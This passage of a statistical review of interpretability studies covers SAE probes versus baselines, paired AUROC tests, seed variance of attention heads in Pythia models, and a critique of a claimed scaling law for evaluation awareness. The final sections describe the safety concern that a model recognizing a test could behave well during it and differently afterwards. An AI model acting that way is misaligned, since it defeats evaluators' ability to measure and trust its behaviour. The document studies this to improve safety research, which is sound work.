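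SAEs come in many widths and sparsity levels, so a researcher who tried them all and reported the best test score would probably find an advantage on many tasks by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the highest validation AUROC for each task and records that method's test AUROC. They ran this once with five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUROC measures how much the practitioner gains from having SAE probes available.

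With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. With scarce or imbalanced data, it chose SAE probes in up to 40 tasks, again with no average gain. Adding candidates can itself lower test performance, because each extra probe is another chance for a lucky validation score, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. But SAE probes also did worse when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline. They acknowledge that they used test scores to decide which SAEs to keep, a leak that would favour SAEs and so can't explain the negative result. They also used the layer where the baselines did best, which favours the baselines.

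An earlier study by Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's maximum over all tokens in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had read only the last token. They tried the pooled version on a random selection of their tasks, and the SAE win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Then they gave the baselines access to all tokens too, through an attention probe, and it fell to 8.7%. (These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, so the rise and fall involve only a handful of datasets.)

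*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, accepts this as direct evidence that the baseline matters but warns against attributing every positive SAE result to pooling, since the studies also differ in features, classifiers and data. SAEs also did worse than logistic regression in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generated artificial activations from known features. Logistic regression recovered those features with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

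Attention probes have since become stronger baselines. On a dataset of commonsense moral judgments, Kantamneni and colleagues' version scored 0.86 and Kramár and colleagues' newer version scored 0.94 on the same language model. The newer version first passes the activations through a small neural network. If a paper reports only that it beat "an attention probe", its baseline could be 0.08 below the best available.

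### Two probes, one test set

Suppose probe A has an AUROC of 0.88 and probe B has an AUROC of 0.85 on the same 200 positives and 200 negatives. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives standard errors of 0.0175 and 0.0194 for these AUROCs. If the probes had been tested on separate examples, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{0.0175^2+0.0194^2}=0.026$. The difference of 0.03 would then be 1.15 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.25.

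But both probes read the same activations, and an ambiguous example tends to fool both. When a test set happens to contain many such examples, both scores fall and the difference hardly moves. A paired test takes this into account by subtracting the covariance:

$$z=\frac{A_1-A_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROCs over repeated draws of test examples. If $r$ is 0.8, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.012, $z$ rises to 2.5 and the p-value is 0.01. The 95% interval for the lead is then 0.007 to 0.053, compared with −0.021 to 0.081 in the unpaired calculation. If $r$ is 0.5, the p-value is about 0.1. Two published AUROCs and their separate intervals are therefore not enough to judge a 3-point lead, because $r$ can't be calculated from them.

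DeLong's test estimates the variances and covariance of the two AUROCs from the scores. The paired bootstrap described by Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) in *pROC* redraws the test set 2,000 times by default and records the difference between the two AUROCs each time. Both methods need the individual scores, which is a good reason to publish them.

Comparisons between probes also need a proper test set. Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, which uses each example for testing in one fold and for training in the others, so results from different folds are not independent. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of models with equal expected performance. DeLong's test gave a significant difference 21% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time after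 30 repetitions.

### Nine datasets from three sources

A paired test on one dataset can show that probe A beats probe B on that dataset. Using A on a new task requires knowing how its lead varies across tasks, and in estimating that variation each dataset counts once, however many examples it contains. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences on each dataset by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour one method. Repeated runs on the same dataset don't count as additional datasets. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), which tests language models on tabular data, averages up to five runs on each of its 24 datasets before doing any significance tests.

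Kramár and colleagues' published medians allow the same calculation for the AlphaEvolve design.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | AlphaEvolve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Deontology | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| News: technology | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
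| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| News: entertainment | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The mean AUROC difference is 0.029, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.052. Leaving out commonsense morality lowers the mean to 0.020. All seven non-zero differences favour AlphaEvolve, which gives a signed-rank p-value of 2/128, or 0.016. The p-value would stay below 0.05 even if rounding hid two tiny losses for AlphaEvolve.

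This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the datasets share a source. According to Kantamneni and colleagues' list, the first five come from one ethics collection and the three news datasets from another source. Averaging within sources leaves three differences, of 0.036, 0.020 and 0.020. They all point the same way, but a signed-rank test on three values can't produce a p-value below 0.25. The AlphaEvolve design is probably better on tasks like these, but there is little evidence about other kinds of tasks. Some of its lead may also come from seeing the whole prompt, since logistic regression read only the last token.

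Other claims rest on even fewer tasks. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found that adding many negative examples to a few positive ones raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty detection, averaged over the five best-scoring probes. They used ten seeds, but these reshuffle the data rather than add tasks, so a claim about tasks in general has a sample size of two.

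### From tasks to models

Kramár and colleagues trained 900 probes per design for the table above, all on one language model, Gemma-2 9B. Their result can support a claim about other tasks on that model, but it provides no information about how the lead varies between models. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of two models.

A method's lead can vary a great deal from one model to another. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares confidence scores rather than probes, but the same statistics apply. One score, self-verification, is the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct, and the baseline is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, self-verification was 0.331 above the baseline in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.048 below it in a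 distilled DeepSeek model of similar size. The mean lead over all five models is 0.148, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.34 when the models are treated as a sample from a population. The item-level interval for Qwen2.5-7B alone is 0.293 to 0.369.

Phalod published 20 such item-level intervals from a paired bootstrap, covering two datasets and two prompt wordings, and labelled them exploratory because they are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Thirteen exclude zero, eight in favour of self-verification and five against. Judging from the published intervals, all 13 would remain significant after a correction that holds the false discovery rate at 5%, and nine would remain significant after the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The four that fail the Bonferroni correction include both TruthfulQA results in favour of self-verification,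 which come from Qwen2.5-7B.

Those two results also depend on the baseline. With the default prompt, self-verification scores 0.667 on TruthfulQA in Qwen2.5-7B, 7.4 points above the average log-probability. The total log-probability takes as little compute as the average and scores 0.742, though on a slightly different task, because it sometimes selects a different answer.

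## The same model trained again from different random seeds

Phalod's five models differed in design, training data and tuning all at once. Retraining a model from a new pretraining seed while keeping all of these fixed is a much smaller change. A finding that doesn't hold across seeds is unlikely to hold across model families.

Most of the evidence comes from one collection of models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Together with the five original runs, this makes fifty models, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The seed determines both the starting weights and how the documents are shuffled before they are packed into training sequences, so two models of the same size can differ because of the weights, the data order or both.

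### When the heads appear, and where

Trott's experiment on previous-token heads uses the nine new seeds of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). At 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000, Trott gave each model sentences from English stories and scored every attention head:

$$R_h=\frac{A_h(2,1)+A_h(3,2)+\dots+A_h(n,n-1)}{n-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention at token $i$ that goes to the previous token. The sum starts with the second token because the first has no predecessor. If a head gives the previous token 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of its attention in a five-token sentence, its score is 0.75. Trott averaged the scores over sentences and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

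That highest score began to climb near step 1,000 in every seed. The saved checkpoints around this point are steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the runs agree to within a factor of about two, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show finer differences. The layer containing the highest-scoring head varied between model sizes, and between seeds even in the smallest size, with only a weak tendency towards the middle layers. Trott also tried a different score, the ratio of previous-token attention to the attention a token gives itself. This left the timing results the same but changed the results for where the heads are, so their location depends partly on how they are defined.

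In larger models the heads appeared earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores, all with p-values below 0.001. Some of this may be an artefact of taking the maximum score across heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the best of 384 will usually score higher than the best of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike. The comparison also covers only four model sizes, however many seeds each one has.

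### 576 points from 36 runs

Trott fitted a single smooth curve to the highest scores from all the models, using only the logarithm of the training step as input. The curve explained 95% of the variance ($R^2=0.95$). Nine seeds, four sizes and 16 checkpoints make 576 points, but they come from 36 networks. Successive checkpoints of a run are the same weights after a little more training, and a run that is below the curve at one checkpoint will probably be below it at the next. If the errors within a run have a correlation of $\rho$, the points are worth about

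$$\frac{576}{1+15\rho}$$

independent ones. That is 68 when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 36 when it is 1. Even 36 may be too many, because the small models lag behind the curve as a group.

The $R^2$ would also be high if the seeds agreed much less. Suppose half the points come from early in training, where every run scores 0.1, and half from late in training, where the runs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The final scores would range from roughly 0.55 to 0.95, but a curve through the two averages would still have an $R^2$ of 0.95, since nearly all the variance is between early and late. Trott's correlations between training trajectories, which average 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, have the same weakness, because any two curves that rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

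A better approach is to reduce each run to one number, such as the step at which its heads appear, and compare the 36 numbers. Trott does this when testing the effect of size.

### Five ways to share a mechanism

Trott describes five respects in which two models might share a mechanism and gives a template for a claim about each. The table applies these templates to previous-token heads and gives the result of the Pythia experiment, which tested two of the five claims.

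| Respect | Testable claim | Trott's result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | In every seed, some heads pass on the identity of the previous token, and removing them harms predictions that need it | Not tested; the score shows only where a head attends |
| Developmental | The heads appear after about 2 billion training tokens in every seed | Supported |
| Positional | The heads are halfway through the layers in every seed | Little support |
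| Relational | Induction heads are in the layer immediately after the previous-token heads | Not tested |
| Configurational | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space in every seed | Not tested |

The developmental claim has the best support, but all 36 runs share a batch size and a learning-rate schedule. The learning rate rises during roughly the first 2,000 steps, which is when the heads appear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) warn in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that this warm-up may distort what researchers see early in training. Adding more seeds would not resolve this problem, because every seed has the same warm-up.

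A differently trained model suggests that training steps predict when induction heads form better than tokens do. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127M-parameter Llama-style model with batches of about 16,000 tokens, compared with Pythia's 2 million. Its induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, formed after about 21 to 42 million tokens, 50 to 100 times fewer than the 2 billion in the table. But this took about 1,300 to 2,600 training steps, close to the Pythia figure. This is only one comparison, but a range of 1,000 to 2,000 steps fits both sets of models.

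Fittschen and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence on position. They started three runs from identical weights in all layers and changed only the embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer. No previous-token or induction head was in the same place in all three runs, and no two runs had an induction head in the same place. When the starting layers came from a model already trained on English, the induction heads were in nearly the same places, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.83 between runs. Models fine-tuned from a common base will therefore probably have their heads in similar places, but this is weak evidence about models trained separately. The English-trained model is also a counterexample to the strict form of the relational claim, since it has a previous-token head in layer 1 and an induction head in layer 5.

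*Polymorphism Is Rotation* compares activations across nine seeds of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed activations from the deeper layers of another less accurately than a constant prediction would. With a rotation fitted to the pair of models, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Individual latents still matched poorly, with average correlations between seeds of 0.25 to 0.44, so the rotation aligns the space as a whole better than it aligns single features.

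### The same ability in different heads

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studied ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It measured how well the distance between a model's activations for the word in the two phrases predicts people's judgments of how related the meanings are. Across nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this predictive power developed along very similar paths during training, and attention to the disambiguating word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

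This result comes from the same nine networks as Trott's, so it is not an independent replication. It may even reflect the same heads, because the disambiguating word always came directly before the ambiguous one. In the original Pythia-14M, one of the two main heads attended to whatever came just before the noun, so in "friendly sort of lamb" it mostly ignored "friendly". Rivière and Trott showed by ablation that the two heads contribute to the ability, but only in that original model. They also describe the seeds as trained on the same tokens in the same order. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the order differed as well as the starting weights, so the starting weights may not determine the layer.

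In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the function of attention heads in ten runs of Pythia-160M on indirect object identification. They patched in the outputs of chosen heads from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model switched to that answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of 1,000 prompt pairs.

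| Smallest sufficient set | Runs |
|---|---|
| 1 head | 2 |
| 2 heads | 4 |
| 3 heads | 3 |
| 5 heads (smallest found) | 1 |

All ten runs reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the task. Counting the heads that pass exaggerates small differences, because a head that works on 91% of pairs passes while one that works on 89% fails. But the underlying rates also differ widely. The best single head was enough on 99.4% of pairs in one run and on 23.6% in another.

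Some of this variation occurs within a single training run. In a run that He and colleagues followed closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set changed size twelve times. Two seeds may therefore differ at their final checkpoints partly because of when training stopped. Separating this effect from the effect of the seed requires several late checkpoints from each run.

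He and colleagues also examined five models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differ only in seed, and in each of them exactly one pair of heads was enough. Seed variance therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, so it is risky to measure it in one suite of models and assume the same variance in another.

### Fifty runs and two outliers

Different runs' outputs agree more than their heads do, but less than their accuracy scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds on multiple-choice tests, but when they compared the runs answer by answer, Cohen's kappa settled at about 0.5. If two runs would give the same answer to 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Kappa had been about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were barely above guessing. The suggested explanation is that all runs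 begin with the same wrong default answer.

Fehlauer and colleagues looked at whole probability distributions for the next token, in five seeds of each size. They measured the difference between seeds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that two seeds give to each possible token $s$. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Between steps 16 and 256 the seeds became much more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart again as they began to use context, even though every one of them was getting better at prediction. Previous-token heads appear in this same period, so a mechanism can emerge on a common schedule while outputs diverge. Larger models later converged slowly, but the smallest finished about as far apart as they had started. Rare words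 ended up less similar across seeds than they were before training.

Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues saw this in none of the other 48 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of such runs at 410M is about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to show whether instability grows with model size. But a researcher who had picked one of the ten runs at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

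Van der Wal and colleagues tried to recognize outlier runs from statistics of their weights. They sorted the checkpoints into five states and used the time spent in each to predict final accuracy. The $R^2$ was 0.99 for the 410M runs but 0.03 for the 160M runs, which include no outliers. Two extreme runs out of ten can produce a high $R^2$ almost by themselves, so the method probably detects failed runs rather than ranking normal ones. It also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time stopping a bad run saves little compute.

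### Models that exist in only one seed

Developers of large models rarely release a second seed, which can make generalization across seeds hard to study. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but that group did not release them. Trott argues that the question is important even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers can use the open suites Pythia or OLMo 2, and a study of position needs several seeds but no intermediate checkpoints. Trott also calls for more open models trained under controlled conditions.

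This is a good reason to compare seeds when a model has been trained from several. It does not help someone who has found a circuit in a large model trained from only one, because seed variance can't be estimated from a single run. They can limit the claim to that model, which is sensible if people are using it, and Trott accepts that generalization is not a concern for research of this kind. To claim more, they have to use an estimate of seed variance from smaller models.

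It is unclear how well the stability of small models across seeds predicts the stability of large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how seven kinds of linguistic information develop during training, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between model sizes. They conclude that stability in small models strongly indicates stability in larger ones. But these correlations pool all tasks and checkpoints, so they mostly show that models of every size learn in the same order. They do not measure whether results vary as much between seeds in small models as in large ones.

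Attention heads may become less reproducible with depth. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* matches each head to the most similar head in the same layer of retrained models. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, and the dip was deeper in models with more layers. Changing the optimizer from Adam to AdamW made the heads of deeper models more stable and barely changed prediction quality. The largest models in that study have 12 layers and 124 million parameters, so applying this trend to larger models takes as much extrapolation as applying the more encouraging one from Fehlauer and colleagues.

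Above 410M parameters, there is some evidence about how behaviour varies between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Average performance on downstream tasks was stable, at 54.0 to 54.5 points. The study also tested whether training on an artificial language first improves the model's grammar, and the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the observed one.

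The largest models whose mechanisms these studies compared across seeds have 410 million parameters. Qwen2.5-72B, which Armstrong and colleagues tested, is about 175 times as large. The small models are enough to refute the claim that retraining always puts a head in the same place, so researchers who identify "the" head for a task in one large model should not expect to find it in the same place in another. The agreement on timing is weaker evidence about large models, because it would have to hold at much larger sizes and under different training schedules.

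## A scaling law for evaluation awareness drawn from fifteen models

Extrapolating from small models to large ones would be safer if a result changed with size in a regular way. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues claim to have found such a pattern for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. This ability worries safety researchers because a model that recognizes a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

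Asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test is an awkward way to measure evaluation awareness, because the question itself suggests a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used probes that read the activations of one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size.

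### From 203 questions to a power law

The probe comes from 203 contrast items. In one of them, a user asks whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, and the researchers fill in "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other. At each layer, they subtract the average activation for real use from the average for testing, then scale the difference to length 1 to get that layer's direction. The calculation uses no random numbers, so there is no probe seed to vary, though a different set of contrast items would give a different direction.

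The test set has 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labelled as tests and half as real use. At each layer, the researchers project every token's activation onto the direction, average the projections over each prompt, and compute an AUROC from the averages. They keep the best layer for each model and plot the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 against the model's size.

Measuring distance from 0.5 treats an AUROC of 0.3 the same as one of 0.7, although at 0.3 the probe ranks real requests above tests, the reverse of its design. A reason to ignore the direction's sign is that it is hard to interpret, since the direction comes from answer tokens but the scores come from whole prompts. But two models could then count as agreeing even if the same contrast pointed in opposite directions in them.

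A power law for this distance has the form

$$|\text{AUROC}-0.5|=a\,N^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues give neither $a$ nor $b$, and their plot shows a smoothed trend line instead of a fitted power law. They want the law to forecast larger models, and for that the exponent is essential. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so any law with a positive exponent must fail at some size. Starting from the AUROC of 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found at 70 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.2 predicts a perfect probe at about 700 billion parameters, and an exponent of 0.1 at about 7 trillion.

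The AUROCs have no confidence intervals either. The only display of uncertainty is shading in the layer-by-layer plots, which shows how much the models in a family differ. With 200 prompts of each kind and independent errors, two models with the same true AUROC of 0.75 would have measured AUROCs more than 0.067 apart in one comparison out of 20. Small steps along the trend line could easily be sampling noise.

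### Which fifteen models

The abstract refers to 15 models from four families, but the models that the paper names in those families add up to ten.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Models | Part of the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1 | 8, 70 | 2 | Yes |
| Phi-3 | 3.6, 14 | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 to 32 | "Several" | No |

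The other five are most likely Qwen models, which the researchers tested but left out of the main analysis. If so, the law is based on ten models, and only Gemma-3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend within a family.

A correlation estimated from only 15 models is very uncertain. The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient for size and AUROC, so suppose it were 0.7. The standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation $r$ to $\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models. The transformed value is 0.867, with a standard error of 0.289. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.89. Size would account for less than a tenth of the variance in scores at the lower end of that interval and about four fifths at the upper end.

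For ten models, the interval is 0.13 to 0.92. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent, although half of them are Gemma-3. Counting each family as one observation leaves four observations and widens the interval to −0.80 to 0.99. Chaudhary and colleagues also conclude that size matters more than family, which is difficult to establish when two of the four families have only two sizes each and another has only one.

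### Leaving out Qwen

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because of "anomalous awareness patterns", which they connect with reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size. The abstract of their online summary, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open Weights*, still describes a plan to look for the trend in "the Qwen and LLaMA families". Qwen was therefore one of two families in the original plan, and the researchers dropped it after seeing its results.

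The researchers disclosed the exclusion and published the Qwen plots, so readers can judge it. But dropping a family because it doesn't fit makes a trend much easier to find. Suppose size had no effect, so that each family's scores were equally likely to rise or fall. The three retained families with more than one size would all rise one time in eight. If the researchers could start with four such families and drop one, the chance of being left with three that all rise would be 5 in 16. The false-positive rate would increase from 12.5% to about 31%.

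The researchers also applied the exclusion unevenly. Gemma-3-27B performed best at layer 3, unlike the rest of its family, and they compared this with Qwen-2.5-32B, which peaked at layer 2. They suggested that a training choice shared by the two families might have caused the anomaly, yet they kept Gemma. A rule fixed in advance, such as excluding any model that can complete the test prompts from memory, would have treated both families alike regardless of their AUROCs.

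### Eleven models with Qwen restored

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same contrast items and the same 400 test prompts on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or deployment. Relative depth is the position of the best layer, from near 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

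| Model | AUROC at best layer | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
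| Gemma 2-27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers in Qwen, while it declines throughout in Gemma 2. Manek concludes that a universal power law does not hold. The second-smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, has the highest AUROC, though it gave a usable answer to the direct question on only 60% of prompts.

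Manek also ran two checks for contamination, since Qwen might have shown its odd pattern because it had seen the test set. In the first, each model read the first 60% of each of 50 SAD questions and continued it. Manek measured the overlap between the continuation and the real ending with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A model that had memorized the questions should score high. All 11 models scored between 0.114 and 0.158, and Qwen did not stand out.

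The second check used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Manek divided each model's perplexity on 100 of the test prompts by its perplexity on 100 similar items from another part of SAD. Familiarity with the test prompts should bring the ratio below 1, but the ratios ranged from 1.18 to 6.31.

These results make simple memorization unlikely. A positive control, such as a model deliberately trained on the test set, would make them more convincing by showing that the checks can detect contamination. As Manek acknowledges, the comparison items in the perplexity check also share some question text with the test prompts, so a model could be familiar with both. Five of Qwen's six ratios are lower than any ratio in the other two families, which is at most weak evidence that Qwen models are more familiar with the test prompts. The earlier suspicion about Qwen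 came from mathematics benchmarks, so it was not direct evidence about SAD.

### The best of 46 layers

Both studies choose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the AUROC, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their 80 layers. This inflates the AUROC, as picking the best of many seeds does, and inflates it more in deeper models because they have more layers to choose from. Larger models tend to be deeper, so this selection alone can make the AUROC rise with model size.

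With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC is 0.029. Gemma 2-27B has 46 layers. If all 46 were useless and independent, the best of them would stay below a threshold 95% of the time only if each one did so with probability $0.95^{1/46}$, or 99.89%. That puts the threshold 3.06 standard errors above chance, at

$$0.5+3.06\times0.0289=0.588$$

Gemma 2-27B's reported AUROC is 0.586. If Manek had fixed the layer in advance, this score would have had a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. Treated as the best of 46 scores from independent layers, it has a p-value of 0.064, or 0.12 if scores equally far below 0.5 would also have counted.

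The bias is small compared with the differences in the table. The best of 16 independent layers with no signal averages 0.551, and the best of 80 averages 0.570, so going from a shallow model to a very deep one adds about 0.02. The bias matters most for scores near chance. Nguyen and colleagues' 0.816 is 11 standard errors above 0.5, and no plausible number of layers could produce it by luck.

Neighbouring layers also carry similar information, so Gemma's 46 layers are not independent. If they behaved like 10 independent layers, the threshold would fall to 0.574 and the score of 0.586 would pass. It would pass with up to about 35 independent layers (or 17 if either sign counts). Gemma's result is therefore probably better than chance, but the published figures can't establish this.

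A permutation test could show whether the best layer's AUROC is higher than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the 400 test labels, recomputes the AUROC at every layer from the stored scores without rerunning the model, and keeps the highest. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how high the best layer's AUROC gets by chance. Each shuffle applies the same labels to all layers, which preserves the correlation between them, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the effective number of independent layers. Nguyen and colleagues' control didn't account for choosing the best of many layers, because they compared that layer only with random directions at the same layer. The researcher can also get an unbiased estimate of the AUROC by choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting its score on the other half.

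Selection also makes the location of the peak unreliable, which affects Manek's main finding that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. If several distant layers have nearly equal AUROCs, a few prompts determine which is highest. In Gemma 2-27B, whose AUROC is close to chance, the best layer could be almost anywhere. Resampling the prompts and recording the best layer each time would show how reliable the table's depths are.

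### Turning the same tests on Manek's results

Manek's claim that Qwen's scores rise and fall depends largely on the drop from 0.792 at 3B to 0.690 at 7B. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives standard errors of 0.0225 and 0.0263, so the standard error of the difference is 0.035, $z$ is about 2.9, and the p-value is 0.0032. But this pair has the largest difference of the 15 pairs that six models make. The Bonferroni threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033, so the drop is barely significant after correction.

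A paired test would probably give a clearer result, since both models read the same prompts. However, layer selection slightly favors the 3B model, which had more chances at a high score because it has 36 layers and the 7B model has only 28.

The evidence for other drops is stronger. From Gemma 2-2B to 27B the AUROC falls by 0.170, with an unpaired $z$ of 4.6, although the last step, from 9B to 27B, isn't significant by itself ($z$ = 1.9). From Llama 3.2-1B to 3B it falls by 0.179, with a $z$ of 5.6. Manek draws no scaling conclusion from Llama because it has only two sizes, which are close together, but this drop is still the clearest counterexample in the table to the claim that larger models always score higher.

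All these tests are at the item level, so they show that two particular networks differ. They can't show that size caused the difference, because each size comes from one training run. Suppose a smooth law held, but AUROC varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 among models of the same size trained with different seeds. The difference between two networks would then have a standard deviation of 0.07, and Qwen's drop of 0.102 would be unremarkable. The drops in Gemma and Llama would still be hard to explain. The 0.05 is only an illustration, because neither study reports how much this probe's AUROC varies across pretraining seeds.

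The correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size supports the same conclusion. Over Manek's 11 models it is −0.55, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with a strong positive trend across these three families. Within Qwen alone it is −0.12, but with six models the interval runs from −0.85 to 0.77. Including Qwen therefore removes the support that the law gained from excluding it, but doesn't show that size has no effect in Qwen.

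### What the probe picks up

A high AUROC is evidence of evaluation awareness only if the probe responds to whether a prompt is a test. Nguyen and colleagues checked simpler explanations on the same SAD prompts. Ranking the prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and counting special characters gave 0.598. Gemma 2-27B's probe scored about the same, at 0.586. A permutation test might confirm that the probe's score isn't due to chance, but it would confirm the same for prompt length.

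Word choice may explain some higher scores. Qwen 2.5-14B gets its AUROC of 0.754 at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers because Manek numbers layers from 1. Manek reads activations before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer they are just the word embeddings. Averaged over a prompt, the score is therefore a weighted word count that depends only on which tokens the prompt contains and how often.

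Manek cautiously suggests that large models may represent evaluation context more abstractly and make it available earlier. For the 14B model, a simpler explanation is that tests and real requests use different words, much as a probe on an untrained BERT can predict sentiment from vocabulary. A classifier fitted to word counts alone would show how much of the AUROC in any of these models still needs explaining.

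Prompt format can mislead a probe in the same way. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chats. The probes separated the two almost perfectly. But when Devbunova had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark-style questions, the probe at layer 24 classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout.

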